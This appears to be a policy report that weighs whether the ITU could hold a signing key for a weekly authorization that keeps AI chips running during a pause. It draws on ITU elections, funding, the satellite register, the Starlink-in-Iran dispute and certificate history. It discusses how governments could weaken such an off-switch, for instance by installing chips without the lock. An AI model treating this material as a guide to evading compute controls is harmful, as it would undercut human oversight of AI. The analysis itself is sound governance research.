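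An improper refusal to sign would become public within days, but the ITU might take weeks to correct it, given how long the Council took to meet about the Doha venue. To avoid this delay, the standing instruction could let the deputy sign if the Secretary-General refused without proper grounds. The two normally come from different countries, so a government would have to influence both to cause a halt. The deputy would need separate access to the key, which adds a security risk, but probably a smaller one than leaving the decision to one person.

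The ITU already bars members of the Radio Regulations Board from having the same nationality as the director of the radio bureau. As another safeguard, a signing treaty could also bar citizens of any country that holds another key from controlling the ITU's key. This would exclude Bogdan-Martin if the United States held a key, regardless of her performance.

There is little evidence that ITU officials would abuse a key. Zhao's remarks about Huawei were biased at worst, and no episode in the elections since 2014 comes close to an official shutting down a service on a government's orders. But no Secretary-General has had a power that a government would want so badly, so their past restraint may be weak evidence of how they would handle a key.

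### A government that withholds money

A government that wanted to punish the ITU for refusing to sign could stop paying. If the United States paid nothing, the ITU would lose about 6 percent of its annual income, three times the current cut in percentage terms. The loss would hurt the ITU, but it would not stop a signing machine and would come far too slowly to affect a decision due within a week. After two years of not paying, the United States would also lose its vote.

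Lawful reductions are smaller still, because members can lower their contributions by only up to 15 percent when they choose their units for a new period. For the United States, that would be about 1.4 million francs a year, or about 1 percent of the ITU's budget. A group of rich countries could do more damage together, especially if companies also gave notice and left.

The threat would matter more in the years before a crisis. A Secretary-General who needs 30 units from the United States and wants more from other governments may become cautious about preparing to use the key. Officials might postpone a drill or interpret the grounds for withholding very narrowly without being ordered to. This kind of pressure is hard to detect, and the duty not to take instructions does little to prevent it.

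A signing service would also need its own funding for secure sites and people on call. In May the ITU was drafting a policy that would limit consultants to short assignments and bar them from permanent staff functions, so the people guarding the key would have to be staff. The Deputy Secretary-General told councillors that replacing outside help with new posts would be "financially untenable". Members are considering a method that could raise contributions when a conference gives the ITU new work, but no increase would take effect before 2032.

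The parties to a signing treaty could avoid most of these problems by paying the service's costs themselves, several years in advance, into a fund that no single government could freeze. These costs would be trivial compared with the value of the chips. Running such a service from a budget that members are already cutting would be reckless.

### What the next election could look like

Even if all nine uncounted ballots were protests, about 95 percent of the delegations that voted in Doha wanted Bogdan-Martin to continue. They supported her for her record and program of connecting the two billion people still offline, encouraging safe innovation and making the ITU more efficient, not to decide when AI chips should stop.

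The lack of an opponent is even weaker evidence about future elections, because it is normal for a second term. Sitting Secretaries-General also ran unopposed in 2010 and 2018. Races without an incumbent vary more. Zhao had no rival in 2014, but in 2006 Hamadoun Touré of Mali needed three rounds to beat Matthias Kurth of Germany, 95 votes to 60, according to Converge Digest's *Touré of Mali Elected as Secretary-General of ITU* (2006).

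Bogdan-Martin cannot run for the same post again in 2030, so the next race will have no incumbent. Whoever wins should serve from 2031 to the end of 2034. Ansari's estimates would put the first working switch in that period, so the winner would be the first Secretary-General who could hold a key.

If governments expected the winner to control a key, they would campaign much harder than they did in Doha. The United States and China could each refuse to join the scheme until they knew the result, and might leave if they disliked the result of the next election four years later. It would be safer to give the decision to a separate panel whose members the chip-owning states had accepted in advance and whose terms did not all end at the same conference.

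## The satellite and frequency register

The Master Register, the ITU's record of frequency uses, is the closest the ITU comes to running a global authorization system. An entry gives a radio station or satellite a claim to protection from interference. The United States, China and Russia all rely on it, so it is a good test of whether the ITU could authorize AI chips that belong to rival powers.

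The rules are in the Radio Regulations, which governments first adopted in 1906 and now revise at a world radio conference every three or four years. ITU (2024) published the current edition in four volumes, and most of its provisions took effect in January 2025. The Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's radio staff, keeps the register. The Radio Regulations Board decides cases that the Bureau and a government cannot settle.

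### One constellation from filing to orbit

STEAM-1 is a constellation of 4,408 satellites that Norway filed for in June 2014, judging by its deadlines in an ITU list. It appears to be the first generation of Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Companies cannot file with the ITU themselves, but they can look for a government, not necessarily their own, to file for them.

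In Karina (2024), *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, a member of the Bureau's staff explains the procedure that such a filing follows:

1. The government sends the Bureau a coordination request with the planned orbits, frequencies and signal strengths.
2. The Bureau checks the request against the international table of permitted frequency uses, works out whose systems it might affect, and publishes it. The Bureau has four months for this.
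3. Other governments have four months to object.
4. The governments concerned negotiate until their systems can operate without harmful interference, for example by changing frequencies or the direction of antennas.
5. The filing government notifies the Bureau of the final details. The Bureau examines them again and records them in the Master Register.
6. The operator puts a satellite into orbit, and the government confirms that it is in use. This must happen within seven years of the coordination request.

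For constellations like STEAM-1, a government that does not answer in step 3 generally loses the right to complain about interference later. Silence therefore lets a satellite project go ahead, whereas it would block AI chips under the weekly signature.

No government can veto a rival's entry, and the Bureau can't ultimately refuse one either. If negotiations fail and the Bureau finds that harmful interference is likely, it returns the notice. But if the filing government resubmits the notice and insists, the Bureau must record the entry, along with the names of the governments whose systems are at risk. Such an entry is weaker because its holder must immediately end any harmful interference it actually causes to those systems. If the interference continues, the Board can cancel the entry, according to the treaty text in the Dutch government publication *Radioreglement 1979* (Overheid.nl,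 2023).

### Deadlines for large constellations

Until 2019, a single satellite was enough to secure the rights for a whole constellation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published a US proposal that cited concern about hoarded frequencies and "paper satellite networks" that existed only as filings. In November 2019, governments at a conference in Sharm el-Sheikh adopted deployment milestones for large constellations in certain frequency bands (ITU, 2019).

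An operator can still meet the seven-year deadline with one satellite if it stays in one of the planned orbits for 90 days. But the operator must then launch 10 percent of the constellation within two more years, half within five and all of it within seven. The deadlines for STEAM-1 are as follows:

| Deadline | Years after filing | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2021 | 7 | 1 |
| June 27, 2023 | 9 | 440 |
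| June 27, 2026 | 12 | 2,204 |
| June 27, 2028 | 14 | 4,408 |

STEAM-1 met the first two deadlines. In April 2025 the ITU listed it with 442 satellites, barely more than the 2023 minimum. Starlink had thousands in orbit by then, so the list probably shows the number Norway reported for the milestone rather than a current count.

If a constellation misses a milestone, its entry in the register is reduced to at most ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the 10 percent deadline, twice the number at the 50 percent deadline, or the number in orbit at the final deadline. If STEAM-1 had had 1,500 satellites in orbit in June 2026, for instance, Norway could have kept an entry for 3,000.

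Operators can also get more time. Space Intel Report wrote in November 2026 that the ITU had extended the deadline for a broadband network planned by Open Cosmos but cut the constellation by half. In March, Canada asked the Board for another extension for the MULTUS constellation, which had one satellite out of 80 in the ITU's 2025 list. The ITU can be flexible about these deadlines because a late satellite does little harm, whereas a late signature for AI chips would do more.

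### What an entry is worth

An entry that follows the rules has a "right to international recognition", which means other governments must take it into account when they assign frequencies to their own stations. An ITU paper describes the system as "first come, first served", but an operator has to go through the procedure and gains no priority by starting to transmit early.

Under the Radio Regulations, no private company may operate a transmitter without a license from the government responsible for it, and an entry in the register is not such a license. That government can attach conditions to the license, fine the company or withdraw the license, but the ITU cannot.

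In a recent example that involves AI directly, the FCC approved one million SpaceX satellites on November 25, 2026, which are to form a data center in orbit (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX's 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*). According to Telecompaper's *SpaceX wins FCC approval for data centre constellation in space*, the satellites are "orbital compute modules" that will help meet demand for AI computing. The ITU's members, who were still meeting in Doha that day, had no authority over the decision to license the satellites.

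The ITU's existing powers come closer to covering AI chips in orbit than chips on the ground, because satellites normally need radio links. But the ITU would register the satellites' signals, not the chips. If the Board cancelled a satellite's register entry, the satellite would lose its claim to protection from interference but could keep computing. It could also send much of its data by laser, which the Radio Regulations do not cover because the regulations apply only to frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz.

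### Filing for satellites that may never fly

A government that files early makes later applicants negotiate with it, even if it has built nothing. Filing costs very little compared with building a constellation, so governments have a reason to ask for far more than they need.

China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Most of them belong to two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* (2026) describes the applicant as a new institute that brings together government and industry. By June, Forrester's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) put the number at 244,000, compared with an estimated 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made satellites in orbit.

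If the 2019 milestones apply to all of CTC-1 and CTC-2, China will need about 19,300 of their satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, at least ten times its present fleet, and all 193,428 by the end of 2039. To launch that many in the fourteen years after filing, it would have to average about 38 a day.

China can keep its priority with far fewer satellites. It need not launch any for the two constellations until the end of 2032, and one working satellite in each would then preserve the full claim for two more years. So for nine years, two satellites could be enough to make anyone who files later for the same frequencies and orbits coordinate with China first. The rules would start to reduce the claim only after that. If China had 2,000 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, split evenly between the two constellations, it could still keep rights for 20,000.

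Chinese news outlets replied that the filing was lawful and was not a final deployment plan, according to China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*. They seem to be right on both points, though the lack of a final plan is also what critics complain about. China also has some reason to hurry. SpaceX asked the FCC in July for permission to launch 100,000 more communications satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). A country that waits to file until its rockets are ready may rank behind those that filed earlier.

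A scheme for AI chips would invite similar behavior. Buterin's proposal exempts consumer devices, for example, so companies and governments would have a reason to design powerful chips that count as consumer hardware. Governments did not agree on milestones for large constellations until 2019, and the Chinese filings suggest that there is still plenty of room to exploit the rules. The ITU would have to close gaps in a chip scheme much faster, because a few years of unrestricted computing could defeat the purpose of a pause.

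### How the Bureau checks and cancels entries

The Bureau warns the government some months before the seven-year deadline. If the deadline passes without a satellite in use, the Bureau removes the filing almost automatically.

An entry is harder to remove when a government says the satellite is operating. If reliable information suggests otherwise, the Bureau asks the government to explain and gives it three months. If no answer comes, the Bureau sends two reminders and waits a month after each. It then needs a decision from the Board, and must keep treating the entry as valid until the Board decides. A government can therefore keep a doubtful entry for at least five months by not replying, and probably longer by contesting its removal.

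The Bureau also has few means of its own to verify claims about satellites. The international monitoring system consists of stations that governments have nominated, and governments carry out monitoring requests only "as far as they consider practicable". But other countries can track satellites with radar and telescopes and listen for their signals, so a false claim about a large constellation would soon be discovered.

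The Board usually meets three times a year. Its March 2026 session lasted five days, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The agenda included one request to cancel a satellite's entry, nine sets of requests for more time to bring satellites into use, and disputes about interference and about Starlink's service in Iran. The chair typically proposes a conclusion, and the members adjust it until they all agree. The Board must publish a summary of its decisions, with reasons, within a week of the meeting. A government that disagrees with a ruling can take the matter to the next world radio conference, which may be years away.

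This way of settling disputes is careful but slow, even when the matter is urgent for the government involved. Russia complained of interference to its satellites in a letter dated five days before the March meeting. The letter did not relate to anything on the agenda, so the Board postponed considering it until the next session, in July. If AI chips had needed weekly signatures, at least a dozen would have been due in the meantime.

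The Bureau has also had trouble meeting its own deadlines. In March it was taking 14 months to publish coordination requests, against a limit of four. This frustrates applicants but doesn't shut down any satellites. The delay had been shrinking since May 2025, but that November the Board worried that the ITU's budget would leave too few people for the work, according to an ITU summary of its decisions. The Council has since agreed to strengthen the satellite department for two years, according to another ITU summary.

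### The register and the signature compared

The two systems have little in common apart from the word "authorization".

| | Master Register | Weekly signature |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of control | The frequencies and orbits of a radio station or satellite system | All chips with the lock, together |
| Time allowed | Seven years for the first satellite, fourteen for a full constellation | One week |
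| Who can switch the equipment off | The operator and its national regulator | Any one of the three signers |
| Effect of inaction by the ITU | Existing equipment keeps running | The chips stop |
| How the ITU learns of violations | Reports from governments, monitoring stations and public information | No way of its own to find chips without the lock |
| Main reason to comply | Interference harms the violator too | Fear of a disaster, or confidence that rivals have also stopped |

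The weekly signature has one advantage over the satellite register, which is that a chip with the lock checks the signature itself, so the ITU would not have to trust a government's claim that it had stopped its data centers. For satellites, the ITU depends on governments to report honestly and to act against their own operators. But chips made without the lock are much easier to hide than satellites.

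The largest difference is that the ITU cannot turn off a satellite itself. If it decides that a satellite is breaking the rules, it tells the government responsible, and the government decides what to do. The ITU has therefore never learned how powerful countries would react if it could turn off their equipment.

### Why governments follow the rules

Two operators that use the same frequency in the same area can ruin each other's service. A government that ignores the register therefore risks interference with its own satellites, often immediately. Neither side gains by moving onto the other's frequency, so an agreement to use separate frequencies is largely self-enforcing.

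This is a strong incentive even for governments that distrust each other. Russia has filed for Rassvet-4, a network of 374 satellites intended mainly for military use, according to Telecompaper's *Russia submits filing to ITU for Rassvet-4 constellation of 374 satellites*. The ITU Constitution lets members run military radio as they like, but Russia evidently thinks registration is worth the trouble.

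The incentive is weaker where one side causes most of the harm. Several of Italy's neighbors complain that Italian FM stations interfere with their broadcasts. On the Board's instructions, the Bureau's director wrote to the Italian foreign ministry, asking it to end the interference and shut down stations that Italy had not coordinated with its neighbors. Most of the affected countries that reported back in March saw no progress, according to the ITU minutes. Italy did describe what it had done to meet requests from the European Commission, which, unlike the ITU, could start legal proceedings against it.

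AI chips are closer to the Italian case. A data center in one country does not interfere with a data center in another. A government that keeps its chips running while its rivals pause gains ground on them and suffers no immediate harm. A disaster caused by AI would hurt that government too, but governments disagree about how likely this is.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that disagreement. Suppose a government expects to gain *L* by running its chips through a pause and would lose *D* in an AI disaster, and that its decision to keep going raises the probability of the disaster by *p*. It has a selfish reason to stop only if

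*p* × *D* > *L*.

For two strong radio signals on the same frequency, *p* is close to 1, and engineers on both sides can measure the result. For AI, suppose a government's loss from a disaster would be 100 times its gain from the lead. It would then have reason to hold back only if it believed its own chips added more than one percentage point to the risk. Supporters of a pause generally think the danger is well above that, but the UN panel's September brief put it much lower.

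A serious accident might make *p* look large to every government at once. Governments could then have reasons to comply similar to those they have for radio, at least for a while. But fear may fade over a pause of one or two years, whereas radio interference returns as soon as an operator breaks the rules.

Negotiators could also ask the countries that make advanced chips to sell them only to countries that keep the lock in place. Governments would then benefit from keeping the lock, just as they file with the register because an entry benefits them. But the benefit would come from the chip-making countries, with little involvement from the ITU. It would also be weakest as an incentive for the United States and China, which already have the most chips.

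### Which skills carry over

The Bureau is good at keeping a technical record that rivals are willing to share. It receives filings in a standard format, checks them in the order they arrive, publishes them, and helps governments with poor relations reach a compromise. A signer would also need to treat every member alike, and the Board's practice of publishing its reasons within a week would be useful if the ITU had to explain a refusal.

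The Bureau's experience in examining filings has limited relevance to authorizing AI chips. Its engineers can calculate whether two signals will interfere, using methods and thresholds that governments agreed on in advance. Nobody has an equivalent formula for the danger of an AI system. When a disagreement is hard to resolve, the Bureau usually records who objects and lets the governments keep talking.

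The register also gives the ITU no practice in guarding a secret key or in producing something every week without fail. The 14-month backlog shows how a tight budget can push the ITU far past a treaty deadline, although the comparison is imperfect because a signature takes seconds and a satellite filing can take weeks to analyze.

Keeping a register of AI data centers would suit the ITU better than holding authorization keys. Governments could file the location, owner and computing power of each large site, the Bureau could publish the entries, and other governments could challenge those that looked wrong. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted depends on knowing where the chips are, and a public list would be a start. The register would still need inspectors from another body, because a government that wanted to hide a data center would not file it.

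## Starlink in Iran and other orders to stop

Since October 2023 the Radio Regulations Board has repeatedly asked Norway and the United States to have Starlink terminals in Iran switched off. The terminals are small dishes that connect customers to SpaceX's satellites, and SpaceX can disable them remotely. In July 2026 the Board still saw no progress. These requests are probably the closest the ITU has come to asking someone to stop privately owned machines remotely, which is what withholding a signature would do to AI chips.

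### Iran's complaint

Iran had never licensed Starlink, and nobody had applied for a license. According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, which collects the Board's decisions, Iran reported that people had imported terminals illegally and were using them with subscriptions registered at foreign addresses. The Board asked for details, and Iran submitted measurements showing that a terminal inside the country could reach an internet exchange abroad.

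The Board applied the licensing rule in the Radio Regulations and two conference resolutions. Resolution 25 covers personal communication by satellite. The more specific Resolution 22, from 2019, allows a terminal to transmit from a country only if that country has authorized it, and requires the government that filed for the satellites to keep unauthorized terminals off its system "to the extent practicable". If some appear anyway, the country they are in must do what it can to stop them, and the filing government must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible".

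Norway filed for the main Starlink system and named the United States as an "associated administration". In November 2025 the Board concluded that an associated administration has no obligations, which seemed to excuse the United States. Four months later the Board noted that the United States had itself filed for other satellites that support Starlink, and from then on it addressed both governments directly.

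### Eleven meetings

The Board considered the matter at every meeting from March 2023 to July 2026.

| Meeting | Main decision |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Reminded Norway of the licensing rules and asked Iran for details |
| Mid-2023 | Accepted that a terminal had connected from Iran, and wrote to Norway again after getting no reply |
| October 2023 | Asked Norway and the United States to disable the terminals immediately |
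| Early 2024 | Urged them to act, and rejected Norway's argument that Resolution 25 did not apply |
| June 2024 | Strongly urged them to disable the terminals as SpaceX had done in other countries |
| Late 2024 | Ruled that restrictions on customers did not count as compliance |
| March 2025 | Found evidence of unauthorized transmissions and agreed to prepare a public web page |
| Mid-2025 | Ruled that compliance could involve locating and disabling terminals remotely |
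| November 2025 | Ruled that Iran did not have to find every terminal first, and ordered the web page published |
| March 2026 | Found Norway in breach, and found that the Board could not suspend Starlink's frequencies |
| July 2026 | Repeated its requests after neither government replied |

The Board's request hardly changed after October 2023, though its language grew sharper. In March 2026 it made its strongest finding against Norway, and in the same decision it confirmed that Starlink would keep its frequencies.

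In July, Iran again asked the Board to begin suspending them, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The Board repeated that it lacked the authority. It also declined to apply separate rules on terminals in motion, such as those on ships and aircraft, because only a world radio conference could extend those rules to this case.

### Whether SpaceX could switch the terminals off

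The two governments replied that SpaceX did not sell or activate terminals in Iran, that its contracts ruled out using them there, and that it tied service to the customer's address and the terminal's identification number. They also argued that SpaceX could not feasibly check the location of every terminal in the world. De Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* described the Board as "clearly unimpressed" by the governments' first answers.

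Most of the evidence suggests that SpaceX could locate and disable Starlink terminals in Iran. Users there received a warning message in English and Persian, so the system apparently knew where they were. SpaceX had already cut off service by location in several other countries. In November 2025 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board noted that the company had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area. Space Intel Report wrote in January 2026 that Uganda got its illegal terminals switched off in 24 hours, while Iran had achieved nothing in more than two years.

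SpaceX deleted the accounts for the terminals that Iran identified and permanently disabled the equipment. But the Board saw no evidence that the company had tried to disable any others in the country. Iran said it could not find them all because they were small and portable and its territory was large and mountainous. The Board complained more than once that Iran had not explained what it had done to look for them.

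It is unclear how many terminals were in use in Iran. The Board's decisions give no count. In March 2025 it referred only to reports of "many", while Norway and the United States were still arguing that Iran had provided no evidence of unauthorized terminals in operation. Without a total, it is impossible to tell whether SpaceX disabled a large share of the terminals in Iran or a tiny one.

### The argument over the Board's powers

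The legal objection is stronger than the technical one. The Board acknowledged in mid-2025 that Resolution 22 does not mention remote disabling, but found an "implied requirement" to use any means available. Norway replied that the Board had no mandate to interpret what the 2019 conference had intended, and said it was unwilling to force its operator to act without an explicit rule. By March 2026 the United States was arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers under the ITU Constitution. The Board relied on a clause that lets it consider matters its ordinary procedures cannot resolve.

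The Board's reading seems better, because a duty to cooperate to the maximum extent possible would mean very little if it left out the one measure that works. But any government considering giving the ITU a key would notice that the Board found a duty the text did not spell out, and kept to its view over the objections of both governments it addressed. The United States would probably want a chip treaty to rule out this kind of interpretation.

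### Two ways to see the dispute

In Iran's view, powerful countries ignored a valid rule. Governments everywhere decide who may transmit from their territory, and the United States does the same. Iran took its complaint to the right body and won, but the terminals kept working. On October 4, 2026, Iran summoned Norway's ambassador. Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) quoted an Iranian official as saying that the Board's decisions oblige Norway to prevent the transmissions. Press TV is Iranian state media, but the official described the Board's position fairly.

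The other view is that Iran used the ITU against people who had no other way to get online. Its government censors the internet and has shut it down during protests. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, a group that helps Iranians get around censorship, examined the government's claims about the January 2026 protests. Iran alleged that Starlink had become "a tool for terrorism". ASL19 knew of no independent, credible report of terrorist or sabotage attacks linked to the protests, and it described Starlink as mainly a way for activists and other citizens to keep communicating.

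Iran also has military reasons to object to Starlink. Its foreign ministry accused the United States and Israel of abusing Starlink to interfere in the country, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). Press TV claims that their intelligence agencies use it to contact spies inside Iran during the war. Press TV offers little proof, but at least one intelligence agency has probably considered using Starlink this way.

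Iran also acted against Starlink outside the ITU. APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target if used for military* (2026) reported in October that, according to an Iranian official, the country had managed to disrupt Starlink in January. By December, SpaceX was denying that Iran itself used Starlink, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026).

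Both views are largely right, but the Board could rule on only one of them. Under the ITU's rules, the outcome depends on whether a government has authorized a terminal, regardless of its reasons for refusing. An Iranian's interest in reaching the internet therefore carries almost no weight. In Dubai in 2012, Iran called the vote that gave states a right of access to international telecommunication services. Iran can now demand that its own citizens lose access to such a service without contradicting itself, because both positions concern the rights of states.

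The Board has rejected other complaints from Iran. In July it turned away one about the content of Iran International, a Persian-language television channel critical of the government, because content is outside its mandate. It also said that Iran's complaint about damage the United States and Israel had done to Iran's telecommunication infrastructure was outside its mandate. The Board apparently took up the Starlink complaint because a rule covered it.

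### Interference attributed to Russia

European governments have had the same trouble getting Russia to comply. In July 2024 Space Intel Report wrote that France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had reported satellite interference, which the operators Eutelsat and SES blamed on Russia. In January 2025 Space Intel Report cited the jamming of European satellites and Starlink in Iran as cases in which the ITU was confronting "the limits to its power".

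Lithuania complains of jamming of satellite navigation and of spoofing, in which a false signal makes a receiver show the wrong position. It also reports interference with mobile networks near its border with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. The two governments met, and ITU (2026) lists a report of the meeting, posted in March. By July the interference was continuing, and Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports. The Board urged Russia to prevent the transmissions and told the Bureau to publish the new cases and support another meeting.

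Russia also brings its own complaints to the Board. At the same July meeting, the Board took up a Russian letter about interference that it had put off in March. Russia reported that someone in Ukraine had been deliberately disrupting its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, affecting television and civilian networks. The Board urged Ukraine to follow the interference rules and had the Bureau invite Ukraine to investigate. The Board did not consider which country had invaded the other, and its mandate probably gave it no way to do so.

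Interference sometimes stops after a complaint. The United Kingdom had reported interference on a shortwave frequency that the BBC uses, and in July both China and the United Kingdom told the Board that they had monitored the frequency and found none. The Board's attention may have helped, but its decision does not show why the interference stopped. Ending interference on one shortwave frequency is also a much smaller concession than ending a wartime jamming campaign or pausing AI.

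### What the Board can do about a refusal

The Board can find that a government has broken the rules, ask it to stop, publicize the case and report it to the next world radio conference. It cannot fine a government or give orders to a company.

Even getting a public web page about the case took a long time. The Board called Iran's request for one premature in June 2024 and again late that year. It agreed in March 2025 and ordered publication that November, about 17 months after first deferring the request. Norway and the United States raised concerns about the page, so they evidently cared about it a little, but neither changed its conduct after the Board approved it.

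The Board has more power over the ITU's own records. In July it cancelled the Master Register entry for BLMIT-1, a Chinese satellite network, after China failed to answer the Bureau's requests for evidence that the satellite was operating. Norway lost nothing when it did not reply about Starlink, because the rules let the Board cancel frequencies that nobody uses but do not let it suspend frequencies because of unlicensed terminals.

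In 2026 the Bureau temporarily stopped receiving Iran's comments on other countries' filings, apparently because of the war. On the Board's instructions, it treated Iran as having objected, from February 28 onward, to every filing that might affect Iran. This protected Iran's rights without requiring another government to do anything.

The next world radio conference, in 2027, could give the Board stronger powers. Its agenda already includes unauthorized satellite terminals, and the Board plans to report on its difficulties with Resolution 22. Many governments would probably like a firmer rule, since they also want to control who provides internet service in their countries. Norway and the United States could oppose such a rule, or refuse to accept it once it is adopted.

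### What a key would change

Starlink already has an off-switch, which SpaceX controls. To get the terminals in Iran turned off, the ITU has to persuade a government to pressure SpaceX, and SpaceX has to comply. If either the government or SpaceX refuses, the terminals stay on.

With an authorization key, the ITU would not need either of them. A government that disagreed with a halt could not keep the chips running by ignoring the ITU's letters. Similarly, the Board could cancel China's entry in the Master Register because the ITU keeps that record itself. The ITU's weak enforcement would therefore matter much less once the hardware existed.

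It would still matter for getting the lock into the chips, and then for every new generation of chips. Suppose that all existing AI chips have the lock and stay in service, that every country's AI computing power doubles each year, and that the United States has 75 percent of the total. If American companies then began installing only chips without the lock, the unlocked share of the world's computing power after *t* years would be

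0.75 × (1 − 2^(−*t*)).

This would reach 10 percent in about 11 weeks. After that, even halting all the locked chips would not achieve the 90 percent cut Buterin considers the minimum. A body that met only as often as the Radio Regulations Board might not discuss the problem until it was too late to fix.

Negotiators could learn from Norway's arguments. A duty to install the lock "to the extent practicable" would be nearly useless, because a manufacturer could always find a reason why the lock was impractical in its next design. The treaty would need to specify which chips must have the lock, who inspects them, and what happens to a country that stops installing it.

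### Who might ask for a halt

Iran wanted the Starlink terminals in its territory switched off. The weekly signature could not single out particular chips or one country, because it covers every chip with the lock. A government that objected to a foreign AI service reaching its citizens without a license would have to ask the ITU to stop every locked chip in the world, which would be much harder to defend.

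A country at war might ask anyway if its enemies depended on AI more than it did. It would presumably say the request was about safety, and the danger it described might be real.

The Board's record is some evidence that narrow rules would help. The Board refused to consider Iran's complaints about television content and war damage, although Iran brought them to the same meeting as the Starlink complaint. A signing panel with equally firm limits could reject requests based on licensing, sovereignty or the conduct of a war, and consider only evidence that an AI system threatened a catastrophe.

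A request is harder to judge when it meets the treaty's test but comes from a hostile government with selfish reasons. The Starlink decisions suggest that an ITU panel would grant it, since the Board sided with Iran on the rule without asking about Iran's motives. This is probably the right approach for a safety switch, because a danger is just as serious when a hostile government reports it. But it would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept this approach, since officials there already think the Board went too far over satellite dishes.

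## Certificates, telephone numbers and computing standards

If the ITU held an authorization key, it would have to carry out its own decisions on machines that many governments would want to break into. The ITU has published a standard for digital certificates since 1988, but other organizations have nearly always signed the certificates.

### The certificate standard

X.509 is the ITU standard for the digital certificates used in most secure web connections. *Information technology*, the ITU text of the standard, defines what a certificate contains, the role of the organizations that issue certificates, and the lists those organizations use to cancel them.

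Anyone could impersonate a bank's website, so when a customer visits the site, the bank's server sends her browser a certificate. The certificate contains the bank's web address, its public key and an expiry date. It also has the signature of a certification authority, an organization that has checked that the key belongs to whoever controls that address. The browser already has the authority's public key, which is called a trust anchor because the browser accepts it without further proof. The browser uses this key to check the signature, then has the server prove that it holds the bank's private key.

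If a thief copies the bank's private key, the certificate will pass these checks until it expires. The authority can revoke it earlier by adding its serial number to a signed list of cancelled certificates. But a browser that never receives the list will keep accepting the certificate, which is one reason web certificates now have shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, offers some that last about six days. Websites that use these have to renew them before they expire or browsers will warn visitors away, so roughly weekly renewal already works on the web.

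The organizations with that experience are the certification authorities, most of them companies. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their browsers and operating systems trust. The ITU has no part in this and only maintains the format. The current edition is ITU's *Information technology* (2019), last corrected in July 2026.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers released updates that made their browsers reject DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. The ITU would be harder to remove if manufacturers had wired its public key into the chips, as in Petrie's design.

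### The 1997 memorandum on domain names

In the late 1990s the ITU came close to a formal role in the internet's domain names. In early 1997 an international committee published a plan to add new endings alongside .com. As ITU described it, competing companies around the world would sell names under the same endings, and they would contract a neutral operator to keep the central record. According to ICANNWiki's *gTLD-MoU*, the plan would also have moved management of the whole system from the US government to a self-regulating body with public and private members.

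The committee put the plan into a memorandum that governments, companies and other groups could sign. The ITU's Secretary-General agreed to be its depositary, which meant keeping the official text and recording who had signed. He also invited others to join. He told the ITU Council in June 1997 that he had "taken the initiative" in accepting this role and a similar one for a memorandum on satellite phones (ITU, *Secretary-General's Remarks*, 1997).

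The US Commerce Department published a rival proposal on January 30, 1998, according to Stanford University's *Generic Top Level Domain Name Memorandum of Understanding (gTLD-MoU)*, and the process it started led to ICANN later that year. The gTLD memorandum came to nothing. That autumn, the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference received a paper on requests for the Secretary-General to act as a depositary (ITU, 1998).

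A depositary's work is mostly record-keeping and some diplomacy, so the episode gave the ITU no experience in running a critical system. It does show that a Secretary-General can take on an outside task without waiting years for a conference, which might help if a separate treaty assigned the ITU to sign authorizations for AI chips. But the United States controlled the domain name system at the time, and the ITU's support for a different plan made little difference.

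### Certificates for developing countries

The ITU then tried to help poorer countries set up their own certification authorities. It had launched a project on electronic commerce in March 1998. In September 1999 it signed an agreement with the World Trade Center Geneva and WISeKey, a certificate company (Singh, 1999). The partners expected to put in about $2.7 million a year for three years, according to Computerworld.

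A set of slides on the ITU's website, *The E-Commerce Building Block*, proposed a "common root" for certification authorities, so that certificates from any of them would work with the others. A root is the key at the top of such a system, and its holder vouches for everyone below. It is the closest equivalent in certification to an authorization key for AI chips.

The ITU does not seem to have held that root. ITU (2002) reported that by April 2002 more than 100 countries had asked for help, and that the ITU had played "a key role" in setting up certificate systems in more than ten. Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Mali and Senegal were among the first twelve countries due to have a working service. But according to an ITU brochure, technology companies supplied the software, hardware and consultants. The root key that WISeKey uses belongs to a separate foundation in Geneva.

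The ITU was good at finding partners and persuading governments to take part. This work was useful but gave the ITU's own staff little practice in guarding keys, and after more than twenty years few of the people involved are likely to still work there. It also fitted the advice of experts the ITU consulted on certification authorities, who, according to Tech Monitor, told it to encourage voluntary standards and not to hold back those the market produced.

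### Approving entries in e164.arpa

The ITU has had a role since 2002 in ENUM, a live internet system that turns a telephone number into a domain name so that software can look up internet services connected to the number. The software reverses the digits, separates them with dots and adds "e164.arpa". For example, the Amsterdam number +31 20 535 4444 becomes 4.4.4.4.5.3.5.0.2.1.3.e164.arpa. Reversing the digits puts the country code next to the shared ending, so one organization can manage all Dutch numbers under 1.3.e164.arpa.

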